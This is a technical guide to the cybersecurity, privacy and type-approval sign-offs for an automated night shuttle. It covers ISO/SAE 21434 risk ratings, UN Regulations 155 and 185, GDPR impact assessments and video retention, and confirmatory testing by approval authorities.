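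The standard lists four ways to treat a risk. The team could avoid the risk by giving up remote assistance, but a shuttle stuck behind a van would then block the street until a technician arrived. It could share the risk through contracts or insurance, but these would pay for an injury without preventing it. Accepting the risk is an option only when impact and feasibility are low. The team therefore decides to reduce the risk and sets the goal that false guidance cannot make the shuttle endanger anyone.

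HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport ministry on low-speed automated vehicles, recommends that a vehicle stay safe even if signals from an operations centre are lost or corrupted. It also advises caution about letting remote inputs control the vehicle's motion directly. The shuttle's team follows both recommendations. The shuttle works out the possible paths itself and lets the assistant choose among them, then drives at walking pace while it keeps checking the chosen path with its own sensors. The worst likely result of false guidance is therefore a blocked junction, which the team rates as major rather than severe.

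A second safeguard restricts the workstation, which accepts an assistant's login only with a personal hardware key and can send guidance only while a shuttle has an open request for help. This raises the score for the window of opportunity from 1 to 10 and the total to 23, so feasibility falls to low. Together, the two safeguards reduce the risk from 4 to 2.

The lower impact rating assumes the shuttle can detect oncoming cars in the dark while it is partly in their lane. Only the SOTIF evidence can support that assumption. If the night tests covered only driving in the shuttle's own lane, the impact is still severe and the risk is 3.

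### From a test finding to a closed record

The developer hires penetration testers and gives them an ordinary assistant's account. They send the shuttle 200 instructions that it should reject, and it rejects 197. It accepts the other three because, after a restart, it has no record of which requests for help it has closed, so it acts on guidance meant for an earlier blockage.

In a SOTIF test, three failures in 200 varied runs would give a failure rate of 1.5%, which the team could multiply by the number of such encounters. That calculation is useless here, because an attacker who knows about the restart can cause the failure every time. The engineers have to remove the cause, and the testers then repeat all 200 instructions and look for ways around the repair. The closed record could look like this:

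| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An unauthorised person guides a shuttle that has asked for help |
| First rating | Severe impact, medium feasibility, risk 4 |
| Treatment | Reduce |
| Safeguards | The shuttle proposes and checks the paths; the workstation has hardware keys and limited access |
| Evidence | Verification report, three penetration test findings, analysis of the cause, repair, clean retest |
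| Remaining risk | Major impact, low feasibility, risk 2, with a reference to the SOTIF tests |
| Version | The software, workstation and settings used in the retest |
| Owner | A named security engineer |
| Reopen if | Someone publishes a related attack, or the workstation or the form of guidance changes |

The clean retest shows that these testers failed to break in during the time they had. If they had two weeks and no access to the source code, an attacker with a year and a former employee's help may succeed. The reviewer therefore needs to know how long the testers worked, what access they had and what they didn't test. The zero-event rule has no counterpart that can turn their failure into an upper limit on the probability of an attack.

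### Why this sign-off ages

Six months after release, a researcher publishes a detailed description of the type of workstation the assistants use. An attacker now needs less expertise and no inside knowledge, so the expertise score falls from 6 to 3 and the knowledge score from 3 to 0. The total drops from 23 to 17, which raises feasibility to medium and the risk from 2 to 3, although nobody has changed the shuttle, its route or its software.

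The functional safety reviewer's calculation of brake timing would still hold for the same parts under the same conditions, but the cybersecurity sign-off needs a review date as well as a baseline, and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. For the shuttle, a review every three months would be reasonable, with an immediate review if someone publishes an attack on one of its components.

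Cybersecurity also has no established equivalent of ASILs to determine how thorough the work must be. A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is supposed to define cybersecurity assurance levels. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) gave early 2026 as the expected publication date, but DIN still listed a draft dated July 2026. Until the final version appears, the developer has to justify its own choice of test depth.

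### The two layers of UN Regulation No. 155

Where UN Regulation No. 155 applies, a manufacturer needs a certificate from an approval authority for its cybersecurity management system, which is the set of processes it uses to find, treat and monitor risks from attacks. It also needs the authority to approve the vehicle type with regard to cybersecurity.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the consolidated text, limits the company certificate to three years. The company's processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until no vehicle of the type is in use. The authority may check these processes at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the processes no longer meet the requirements. If the certificate expires or is withdrawn, this counts as a modification of the vehicle approvals that relied on it, and the authority may withdraw those too. A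 developer whose certificate expires in the second month of night service should apply for renewal well before that service begins.

To approve a vehicle type, the authority or its testing service first examines documents, including the risk assessment, the test results and the evidence on suppliers. It then tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, and concentrates on the risks that the assessment rated high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every threat in the regulation's annex, has left out proportionate safeguards or has tested too little. The threats in the annex include staff abusing their access to back-end servers, so an assessment that considered only outsiders would fail.

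The certificate covers the company's processes and provides no evidence about the night cameras. If the cameras affect the vehicle's cybersecurity or the approval documents, the developer must notify the authority, which can confirm the existing approval or ask for further assessment. The British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that records made for ISO/SAE 21434 will be useful for both layers because the requirements map closely onto each other. UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates separately.

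### Amendments adopted in September 2026

The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) met from 14 to 18 September 2026 and adopted two amendments to the regulation and one to its official guidance. None is in force yet, because the parent body is not scheduled to vote on them until March 2027, according to the session report excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026).

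One amendment clarifies which equipment needs a cybersecurity assessment. A draft from May, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, exempted equipment that poses negligible cybersecurity risk and connects only through an approved interface. It also exempted unmodified household, business or industrial equipment that takes only power from the vehicle and meets the applicable cybersecurity rules. A ticket printer that only draws power from the shuttle could qualify for the second exemption, but the new cameras could not.

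The other amendment concerns which authority issues the two approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) says the original proposal would have made an authority refuse type approval if a different authority had issued the company certificate. It also reports that industry associations objected that manufacturers would need several approvals of the same management system, and wanted authorities to be able to accept each other's certificates by agreement. GRVA adopted an amended version of the proposal. If the shuttle's developer deals with two authorities, it should ask both how they will apply the new text.

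The new guidance covers vehicles that one company builds and another modifies. In the July draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a modified vehicle needs a new approval unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original is still valid. This matters if the shuttle was converted from another company's electric minibus.

The regulation still has a gap that affects the remote-assistance link. In April 2026 Britain pointed out that the regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but a company that operates automated vehicles is a customer. An attacker who takes over the operator's workstation could send unauthorised requests to the vehicle. Britain proposed that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. The UN's cybersecurity group decided in June that the proposal needed more work,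 and did not discuss it in September.

The regulation already requires manufacturers to assess interactions with external systems, but it doesn't define how they should manage the operator. The next edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will not fill this gap either. According to Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), the plan is to leave external systems out and refer to other standards for them. If the city's transport company employs the assistants, the shuttle's developer should put the workstation requirements into its contract with the company and check that the company meets them.

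### Known vulnerabilities without a repair

UN Regulation No. 155 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. The shuttle's list of known vulnerabilities will rarely be empty on the day of release, so the reviewer has to judge whether the team has dealt with each one properly. An invented list for the new cameras and other parts could include these:

| Vulnerability | Can an attacker use it? | Decision |
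|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the camera's image software | Only through the camera's service port | Accept until the update in six weeks, if the port is secure |
| Default password on that service port | Yes, within minutes in the depot | Repair before release |
| Flaw in the passenger display | Yes, but the display has no connection to the driving computer | Switch off the affected function and repair it within 30 days |
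| Flaw in a communications chip, with no repair available | Nobody knows yet | Treat it as usable until tests show otherwise |

The first two entries show why the reviewer must read the list as a whole. One person might accept the image flaw because the port protects it, and another might accept the password because the port gives access to nothing important. Together, these decisions would leave the camera images exposed.

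UNECE requires manufacturers to mitigate vulnerabilities that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", but doesn't give a number of days, so the developer has to set deadlines in advance for each level of risk. Every temporary acceptance of a risk also needs an owner and an expiry date, because otherwise it will become permanent. A flaw that is still open because the supplier hasn't issued a patch is no less risky. If no safeguard can block the attack in the meantime, the team may have to remove the function or keep the vehicle in the depot.

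### Evidence from suppliers

The camera supplier knows its software better than the shuttle's developer does, but may not want to hand over the details. *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), from the German carmakers' association VDA, recommends an agreement that assigns each piece of work and each document to the customer, the supplier or both. For many documents, including the cybersecurity case, the supplier delivers a short version and lets the customer read the full one on the supplier's premises.

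For the riskiest components, someone at the developer should read the full penetration test report, not only the short version. For the shuttle's camera, that person should compare the report's assumptions with the real vehicle. The supplier may have assumed that a separate filter blocks unknown messages before they reach the camera. If the shuttle has no such filter, the test result does not apply to it, even though the test was sound.

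VDA assigns the vehicle's threat analysis to the manufacturer. The supplier analyses its component without knowing exactly where it will be used, then compares the result with the manufacturer's analysis to check that work. A supplier's certificate cannot replace this comparison. Their agreement should also specify how quickly the supplier must report new flaws, how long it will provide repairs, and what happens if it goes out of business.

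### A flaw found the day before release

On the afternoon before the first night service, an outside researcher reports that the new cameras install software through their service port without checking who made it. The cybersecurity reviewer signed off last week on the assumption that the cameras would reject such software, so she suspends her sign-off until the team has examined the report.

The engineers reproduce the flaw on the release baseline. Altered camera software could hide pedestrians from the shuttle, so the impact is severe. Anyone with a few minutes in the depot could install it, so feasibility is high, and the resulting risk is 5. The daytime shuttles have the old cameras, but the team also tests those shuttles before letting them run the next morning.

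A programmer offers to fix the flaw overnight. The fix would create a new baseline, and the extra check might delay the camera's start-up or images, as authentication delayed the brake messages. Nobody could repeat the fault tests and night tests before the first departure.

Technicians could instead disconnect the service port inside every shuttle and lock the housing. The reviewer could accept this as a condition if the testers confirm that the attack no longer works, and if the functional safety and SOTIF reviewers confirm that the port has no role in their evidence. She would also need proof that nobody has already altered the installed software. If any of this is missing when the first shuttle is due to leave, she withholds her acceptance, which delays the night service. She should not accept the argument that only one researcher knows about the flaw, because nobody can know who else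 has found it.

### What must be in place before and after release

For the night service, the closure evidence could look like this:

| Record | What it must show | Insufficient if |
|---|---|---|
| Item definition | The vehicle, the radio link and the connections to the operations centre | It ends at the antenna. |
| Threat analysis and risk assessment | Ratings, reasons and a review date | Nobody has revised it since the daylight release. |
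| Cybersecurity goals and concept | A safeguard for every risk the team decided to reduce | A safeguard has no requirement or test. |
| Verification and validation reports | Results for the parts and the complete vehicle | The tests used another version. |
| Penetration test report | Scope, time, access, findings and retests | The testers never had an assistant's account. |
| Supplier evidence | The agreement and a review of the full reports | A company certificate replaces evidence about the camera. |
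| List of open vulnerabilities | Risk, owner, temporary safeguard and expiry date | The team has judged each entry only in isolation. |
| Cybersecurity case and assessment report | The argument, an independent judgement and any conditions | The assessor did not see the late findings. |
| Papers for UN Regulation No. 155 | A valid company certificate and the authority's answer about the cameras | The certificate is about to expire and nobody has applied for renewal. |
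| Monitoring plan | Sources of warnings, vehicle logs and a person on duty | Nobody reads the warnings at night. |
| Incident response plan | Who may cut the link, stop the shuttles and inform the authority | Nobody has rehearsed it. |
| Update and support plan | A tested way to repair the fleet and an end date for support | It depends on a supplier whose contract ends sooner. |

The last three records concern work after release, but the reviewer needs them beforehand because her sign-off will start to go out of date on the first night. UNECE requires continual monitoring, including of vehicles already on the road, and vehicle data that help investigators reconstruct an attack. The manufacturer must report the results to the authority at least once a year and confirm that its safeguards still work. iTeh's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, a summary of the standard, describes incident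 response and patching as duties that last until the end of cybersecurity support. The logs may identify passengers, so the privacy reviewer must agree to their contents.

A rehearsal can reveal problems that are hard to see in the written plan. One evening before release, the team pretends that someone has taken over a workstation. The person on duty has to recognise the warning, cut the workstation's link to the shuttles and decide whether the shuttles may continue. Without the link, any shuttle that meets a blocked lane has to wait for a technician, so the night shift needs enough technicians to reach every stopped shuttle.

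## What must be shown before privacy is signed off?

The night shuttle films everyone it passes, most of whom have no say in it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the developer needs a lawful purpose for each recording. It may collect no more data than that purpose requires, must delete the data in time and must address the risks to the people filmed. The team has to film dark streets to develop and test the new cameras, so it must pass a first privacy gate before the first test drive, months before the release decision.

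### What the shuttle records

| Data | Main purpose | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Street video | Driving, and finding failures afterwards | Who was where, when and with whom |
| Cabin recordings | Helping passengers after a fall or in an emergency | Disabilities, illness, private conversations |
| Trip histories | Charging fares and planning the service | Home, workplace, place of worship |
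| Remote-assistance sessions | Guiding the shuttle past an obstacle | People near the shuttle, and how an assistant works |
| Event records | Investigating crashes and faults | Where the shuttle was, and with ticket data, who was aboard |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. According to its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021), even data about worn parts count as personal if someone can link them to a person, for instance through the vehicle identification number. The guidelines don't cover filming in public places, because each country has its own rules on it, so the developer has to check national law before relying on the guidelines for street video. They also leave out questions specific to public transport, although many of their principles apply there too.

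Passers-by cannot realistically consent to being filmed by a moving shuttle. In its privacy notice on video recordings, Volkswagen relies instead on its legitimate interest in developing and testing vehicles to make traffic safer. This legal basis requires the company to weigh its interest against the rights of the people it films, who may object.

### Should privacy be part of the safety case?

Most privacy harms don't involve a collision, and methods designed for injuries handle them badly. If an employee secretly tracked a woman's movements for a year, the severity scale of ISO 26262 would put the hazard in class S0, for no injuries, and it would drop out of the analysis. Privacy also has its own regulator, who can stop the recording no matter how well the shuttle drives.

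Privacy may still belong in the safety case, because blurring images can undermine the evidence on pedestrian detection and a leaked trip history can help a stalker find someone's home. The British specification *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020) counts functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity as system safety, but not privacy. However, it requires the safety case to describe data storage and access.

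That division makes sense for the shuttle too. One list of shared dependencies, such as image quality and retention periods, can provide the cross-references between the privacy argument and the safety case. Anyone who changes an item on the list needs an answer from both reviewers.

### The data protection impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of how a use of personal data could harm people and what the company will do about it. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One example it gives is large-scale systematic monitoring of public areas, which fits a fleet of shuttles with cameras. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommends doing a DPIA early, even where the law does not require one, so that the results can still influence the design.

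The assessment has four parts:

1. The description covers the data, the purposes, the recipients and the equipment. "Improving the product" is too vague a purpose. "Finding late reactions to pedestrians at night" is specific enough to test whether a recording serves it.
2. The necessity test asks whether less data would do. The EDPB's example is a function that only needs to know whether a vehicle is moving. A gyroscope can tell it that without recording the location.
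3. The risk analysis looks at harm to the people concerned. A possible fine for the company doesn't count.
4. The last part lists the measures against those risks.

Suppose an employee wants to follow a woman who walks past the same stop every evening. With unrestricted access to two years of video, he could learn her routine and who she spends time with. The team rates the harm as serious and its likelihood as medium. It then deletes most video within days and provides no way to search for a face. Opening a clip requires a case number and a second person's approval, and somebody outside the team checks the access log every month. The team now rates the likelihood as low, but still rates the harm as serious.

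The developer must ask its data protection officer, an independent adviser, for advice on the assessment. She may not decide what the company records, because she would then be supervising her own decision. The privacy sign-off should therefore name both the officer who gave the advice and the manager who made the decision.

The EDPB is preparing a common form. Its draft *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has separate headings for controllers (the organisations that decide why and how to use the data), contractors, purposes and secondary uses. Consultation on the draft ran until 9 June 2026, and the EDPB encouraged organisations to use it in the meantime. National authorities are to adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it.

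### Prior consultation under Article 36

If a high risk remains after all the measures, the developer must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, as the Irish law firm Matheson explains. Article 36 gives the authority up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law. The authority can add six weeks for a complex case, and the time limit is paused while it waits for information it has requested. If the authority doesn't respond, the developer can't treat that as approval, because the authority can still intervene later.

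Suppose the shuttle's engineers insist on keeping two years of unblurred video from every street, accessible to the whole development team. The assessment would probably still show a high risk, so they would have to either change the plan or allow at least 14 weeks for consultation with the authority, during which they could not film. Changing the plan is usually quicker and leaves the developer with less data to protect.

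### Volkswagen's missing signs

In 2019 Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg because they noticed unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. The car was recording traffic to test and train a driver-assistance system for avoiding accidents. In July 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million.

LfD Niedersachsen's press release *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022) lists four breaches. Magnetic signs with a camera symbol and information for other road users were missing from the car by mistake. Volkswagen had no data-processing contract with the company that carried out the drives, and it had not done a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Its register of processing activities lacked an explanation of the protective measures.

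The authority rated each breach as minor and did not object to the drives themselves, partly because the system was meant to prevent accidents. That purpose helped justify the filming, but it did not excuse the missing paperwork. The shuttle's team could repeat all four mistakes on its first night of test drives, long before anyone at a release meeting would notice.

### How long to keep the night video

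The engineers have good reason to want two years of video. A rare failure may become recognisable only after several similar cases, and old recordings let them test new software on real encounters. But the GDPR allows a company to keep identifiable data only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. It doesn't specify a number of days, so the developer has to justify the period it chooses.

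With 20 shuttles running eight hours a night, the fleet would record 58,400 hours of driving a year, nearly all of it uneventful. The team therefore sets a separate retention period for each purpose the recordings serve. The figures are invented.

| Recording | Form | Kept for | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All street video | Unblurred, inside the shuttle | 7 days | Nobody; software searches it for events |
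| 30-second clips of hard braking, late detection or requests for help | Unblurred, on a restricted server | 90 days | Named safety analysts |
| Random 5% of night driving | Unblurred, on the same server | 30 days | Two named reviewers |
| 600 clips chosen for testing new software | Unblurred, no downloads | While the camera type is in service, with a yearly review of each clip | Test team |
| Clips for training staff and discussing incidents | Blurred | 12 months | Staff who need them |
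| Crash recordings | Unblurred | Until claims and investigations end | Investigators and lawyers |

The 600 test clips total five hours. Each needs a written reason for keeping it, such as an unusual combination of clothing and light, and the team deletes a clip when another covers the same case better. Processing most video inside the vehicle follows the EDPB's general advice to keep personal data there where possible.

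Blurring happens only on copies, after the driving software has used the original images. It does not make a clip anonymous, because a coat, a way of walking or a front door can still identify someone. Blurred clips therefore need a deletion date too.

The developer also can't keep everything in case the police ask for it. The EDPB does not accept fulfilling police requests as a legitimate purpose on its own. Authorities with the necessary legal power can obtain what the company still holds for its own purposes.

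### What the limits cost the safety evidence

Some failures will leave no trace in the event clips. Suppose the detector loses sight of a pedestrian for a second and finds her again before the shuttle has to brake. If this happens once every 30,000 km, a fleet that covers 3,200 km a night will experience it about 9.6 times in 90 nights. Let s be the share of driving in the random sample, n the distance driven and r the failure rate per kilometre. The probability that the sample contains at least one case is

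P = 1 − e^(−s·n·r)

For s = 5%, this probability is 38% after 90 nights and 86% after a year. If the engineers had all the video and knew what to look for, they would almost certainly find a case within 90 nights. A larger sample would help, but 5% already amounts to eight hours of driving a night, about as much as one reviewer can watch in a working day.

The team can recover part of the loss by running a slower, more accurate detector on the stored video while the shuttle is parked, and saving a clip wherever the two detectors disagree. Both may miss the same person in a dark coat, though, so people still need to watch the random sample.

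Blurring can also change what the detector finds. Suppose the team runs the detector on 400 clips and it finds the pedestrian in 388 of them. On blurred copies, it misses 11 of those 388 pedestrians but finds three it had missed before, for a total of 380. The detection rate falls by only two percentage points, but the result changes for 14 clips. The SOTIF reviewer should therefore reject blurred clips as evidence of how well the shuttle detects people. Footage from the track tests can stay unblurred because those tests use dummies and volunteers who know about the cameras.

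After deletion, nobody can check an old label against the original images either. The team keeps the measured distances, light levels and results, and must state in the safety case which evidence a later reviewer can no longer replay. These losses are tolerable as long as the release does not depend on finding rare failures in video of passers-by after the service has started.

### Who may read the driving record

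UN rules also require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), an event log without images designed mainly to establish whether a person or the system was driving. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for automated lane keeping, the log records events such as activation, deactivation, emergency manoeuvres and severe failures, along with the time of each.

For automated driving more generally, GlobalAutoRegs summarises a provision that requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored in the vehicle or on a remote server. In vehicles with manual controls, a display must also show when the feature was switched on and off. Data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. Without that restriction, one user of a shared car could see when another had been out.

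The UN rules deal mainly with what the system records and how to retrieve it, while national and regional law determines who may have the data. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must give certain data to the federal vehicle authority on request, and people with accident claims can request the data they need to pursue those claims. The shuttle's access rules should name the authority, accident claimants and the company's own crash investigators. A passenger can request her own data, but not a copy that reveals personal data about other people on board.

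Some details of the log are still undecided. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses three options for what certain systems should record after a vehicle leaves its ODD. The shuttle's team should keep the log's settings under change control, because each added entry may require another review of the DPIA.

### Changes in EU law and rules elsewhere

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), one EU-wide list would replace the national lists of processing that needs a DPIA. Companies would have to report a data breach only if it is likely to create a high risk, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that it would also change the rule on using data for a further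 purpose, which matters for reusing old street video.

The EU member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and added clarifications on training AI. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. In December, Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks in the Parliament had paused because its largest political group was split. The shuttle's developer should therefore work to the current GDPR.

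Britain kept both the DPIA and prior consultation when it amended its version of the GDPR in 2025. In California, rules in force since January 2026 require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to assess beforehand certain risky uses of data, including precise locations. The businesses do not have to consult the regulator first. China's 2021 rules for automotive data are stricter about street video. A company that films people for driving safety without their consent must anonymise the images before they leave the vehicle, for instance by masking faces. These rules would not allow the shuttle's server of unblurred clips.

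### The closure list

| Record | Insufficient if | If it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and legal basis for each kind of data | One purpose covers everything. | No processing |
| DPIA with the data protection officer's advice | It covers only daylight or the old cameras. | No processing |
| Result of prior consultation, if high risk remains | The team has sent the file but the period is still running. | No processing |
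| Signs on the shuttle and a full privacy notice | The signs are still in the workshop. | No filming |
| Contracts with firms that handle the data | A firm that labels video has only a purchase order. | No data for that firm |
| Safeguards for transfers outside the EU | Nobody has checked where the server is. | No transfer |
| Access rules and log | Every engineer can open every clip. | No access to recordings |
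| Retention periods and deletion | The 7-day deletion exists only on paper. | No recording; later deletions can follow |
| Register of processing and division of duties with the city's transport company | It omits the protective measures. | Complete before the start |
| Procedures for data requests and breaches | Nobody is responsible at weekends. | Manual procedures first, software later |
| DPIA in the EDPB's final format | – | Can be scheduled |

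In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-60/22 that processing does not become unlawful merely because the register or the agreement between joint controllers is missing. Both omissions are still breaches, and one of the four breaches for which Volkswagen was fined concerned the register. The reviewer should therefore make sure both documents are in place before processing starts.

An item can be scheduled for later if the developer can meet its legal duty without it until then. The software that deletes blurred clips after 12 months can arrive six months after the first night, because no clip will be due for deletion by then. It needs an owner and a delivery date well before the first deletion is due. If it is late, somebody has to delete the clips by hand.

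## What must an approval authority see before the vehicle may be sold or used?

The homologation reviewer signs off on the claim that the law allows this baseline of the shuttle to carry passengers on this route at night. In Europe, her main evidence is a certificate from an approval authority. The authority has to see that the company manages safety well, that its tests are credible and that its safety case stands up to questions. In the United States, no federal authority has to see any of this before a manufacturer sells the vehicle.

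### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, the manufacturer submits a design that it intends to build many times. The authority, or a test organisation acting for it (a technical service), examines the documents and tests samples. If the design meets the requirements, the authority issues a certificate, which the manufacturer must have before it may sell any of the vehicles. The manufacturer declares that each vehicle it builds matches the approved type.

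American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards and can order recalls. By law these standards must be objective and measurable, as a braking distance is, and none yet covers how well an ADS drives. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the American car industry, quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". An American shuttle manufacturer would therefore certify the shuttle's brakes and lamps, but not whether it gives way to pedestrians.

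The two systems also treat inconclusive evidence differently. If night tests leave doubt about how the vehicle handles pedestrians in dark coats, an approval authority can refuse the certificate until the developer resolves it, whereas NHTSA would have to establish that a vehicle already in service has a defect.

A vehicle approved for sale may need separate permission to operate. EU law lets each member state regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport. In Germany, for example, a state-level authority must also approve the operating area. American states issue their own permits.

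### The legal position of Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted on two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and also includes countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States, Canada and China. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the regulation, all in favour.

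Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month objection period. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object by the end of January 2027. A government can also let the regulation pass but declare that it will not apply it from the date it enters into force. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* forecast entry into force in "roughly one month", but the treaty procedure rules that out for Regulation No. 185.

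GTR 26 entered the registry of the 1998 agreement on the day of the vote. The official record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists 12 parties in favour, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, and three abstentions, from Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. Registration alone does not bind any manufacturer. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into its national rules, and that a party that decides it cannot must give the others its reason in writing.

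### Requirements and paragraph numbers

The new rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. They rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and reports from vehicles in service, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, also says that the draft emphasizes the safety case and sets no single performance metric.

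GTR 26 and Regulation No. 185 number the same requirements differently. Sections 4, 5 and 6 of the GTR correspond to sections 6, 7 and 8 of the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a November 2026 list of corrections. The GTR numbers below come from the early 2026 draft, and the regulation numbers follow from that correspondence, so an applicant should check both against the final texts.

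| Subject | Duty of the manufacturer (GTR 26 / No. 185) | Check by the authority (GTR 26 / No. 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | 5.1 / 7.1 | 6.1 / 8.1 |
| Test environments | 5.2 / 7.2 | 6.2 / 8.2 |
| Safety case | 5.3 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 8.3 |
| Independent review of the safety case | 5.3.4 / 7.3.4 | Part of 6.3 / 8.3 |
| Confirmatory tests | – | 6.3.3 / 8.3.3 |

Section 4 of the GTR sets the requirements for driving behaviour. Paragraph 4.1.2.1 of the draft states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", and paragraph 4.1.2.6 requires the vehicle to obey the traffic rules of the area where it operates. In May 2026 the drafting experts discussed whether "other road user" should include animals. Some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

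### The audit of the safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of processes an organisation uses to find, control and monitor safety risk throughout a product's life. An authority cannot check every engineering decision, so it audits how the organisation makes them.

Under proposed guidance on paragraph 8.1.5.1 of the regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority or its technical service must confirm that the company's safety policy covers principles and objectives, the inherent risks of work on an ADS, the structure for safety decisions, evidence of commitment, and ways of involving staff in a culture of safety.

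Such a policy is easy to write, so the auditor learns more by following one real decision. For example, she could trace how the shuttle's developer responded to the discovery that the cameras detect a dark coat under a failed lamp only from 16 m away. She would ask who recorded the discovery, who decided that the shuttle should slow to 30 km/h, and how the functional safety engineer learned that she had to repeat her brake calculation. If the engineer found out only by chance, the process failed, even though the calculation is now correct.

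One proposed change to the guidance would make a superficial audit easier to pass. Under the earlier wording, a company should actively develop and maintain competence through structured training. The proposed wording replaces this with "the existence and maintenance of SMS training plans", which a company could have even if nobody had attended a course. An auditor can still ask for proof of competence, because under a neighbouring sentence people whose decisions affect safety should be appropriately competent.

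The Alliance for Automotive Innovation lists several gaps in the draft's audit rules. Paragraph 6.1.4 does not make clear what qualifications an auditor needs. The draft also does not specify how often audits take place or whether one country must accept another's audit. The last gap matters to a company that wants to sell the same shuttle in five countries.

### Credible tests and an independent reader

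The authority also assesses the simulations, tracks and roads used to produce the test results. The run-by-run comparison of simulated and real night drives that the SOTIF reviewer asked for would help with this assessment too. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft requires documents about the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation. The association would prefer authorities to focus on whether the simulation's results are reliable. That is the better priority, because an engineer's qualifications don't show whether the simulation reproduces headlight glare accurately, but an authority can check both.

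Paragraphs 5.3.1 to 5.3.3 require the safety case to contain a description of the system, a safety concept and an argument made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The association complains that the draft mixes showing that a vehicle is safe with showing that it complies with the regulation. A developer can separate the two in its own safety case, as Loba and colleagues do with one branch for the product and another for legal compliance.

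An independent person must also review the case, but the draft leaves open whether that person may work for the manufacturer. The association wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational distance, as ISO 26262 does. The shuttle's functional safety assessor has that distance, but she has judged only one branch of the argument. Before submission, the developer should agree with the authority on who will review the whole case, because finding another reviewer afterwards could take months.

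### What confirmatory tests can confirm

An authority may run its own tests to check the manufacturer's claims. The draft makes these tests optional for each country and does not precisely define their scenarios.

Such tests can hardly measure how often a rare failure happens. Suppose the shuttle reacts late in one of 500 encounters with pedestrians in dark clothing, five times the permitted rate, and the authority stages 20 encounters on a track. The probability that the shuttle passes all of them is

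(1 − 1/500)^20 ≈ 96%

A few runs can, however, disprove a specific claim. According to the safety case, the cameras detect a dark coat under a failed lamp from 16 m away, and the shuttle needs 13 m to stop from 30 km/h. If the authority's engineers measure detection at 12 m in each of three runs, either the claim is wrong or the conditions differ from those the developer tested. Either way, the authority has a reason to withhold approval until the developer explains the difference. The authority should therefore test the claims on which the argument depends most, without telling the developer in advance exactly where the dummy will stand.

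### The competent and careful human driver

Paragraph 3.1 of the draft GTR requires an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The paragraph doesn't define that driver or explain how to show that an ADS meets that level.

Proposed wording for the official guidance treats the phrase as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they determined the level and allowed for national differences. They may compare the ADS with a model of a reference driver, use criteria for good driving behaviour, or combine several approaches. The guidance would not presume that any approach is better than another. If a manufacturer uses data about real drivers, it has to select and process the data appropriately.

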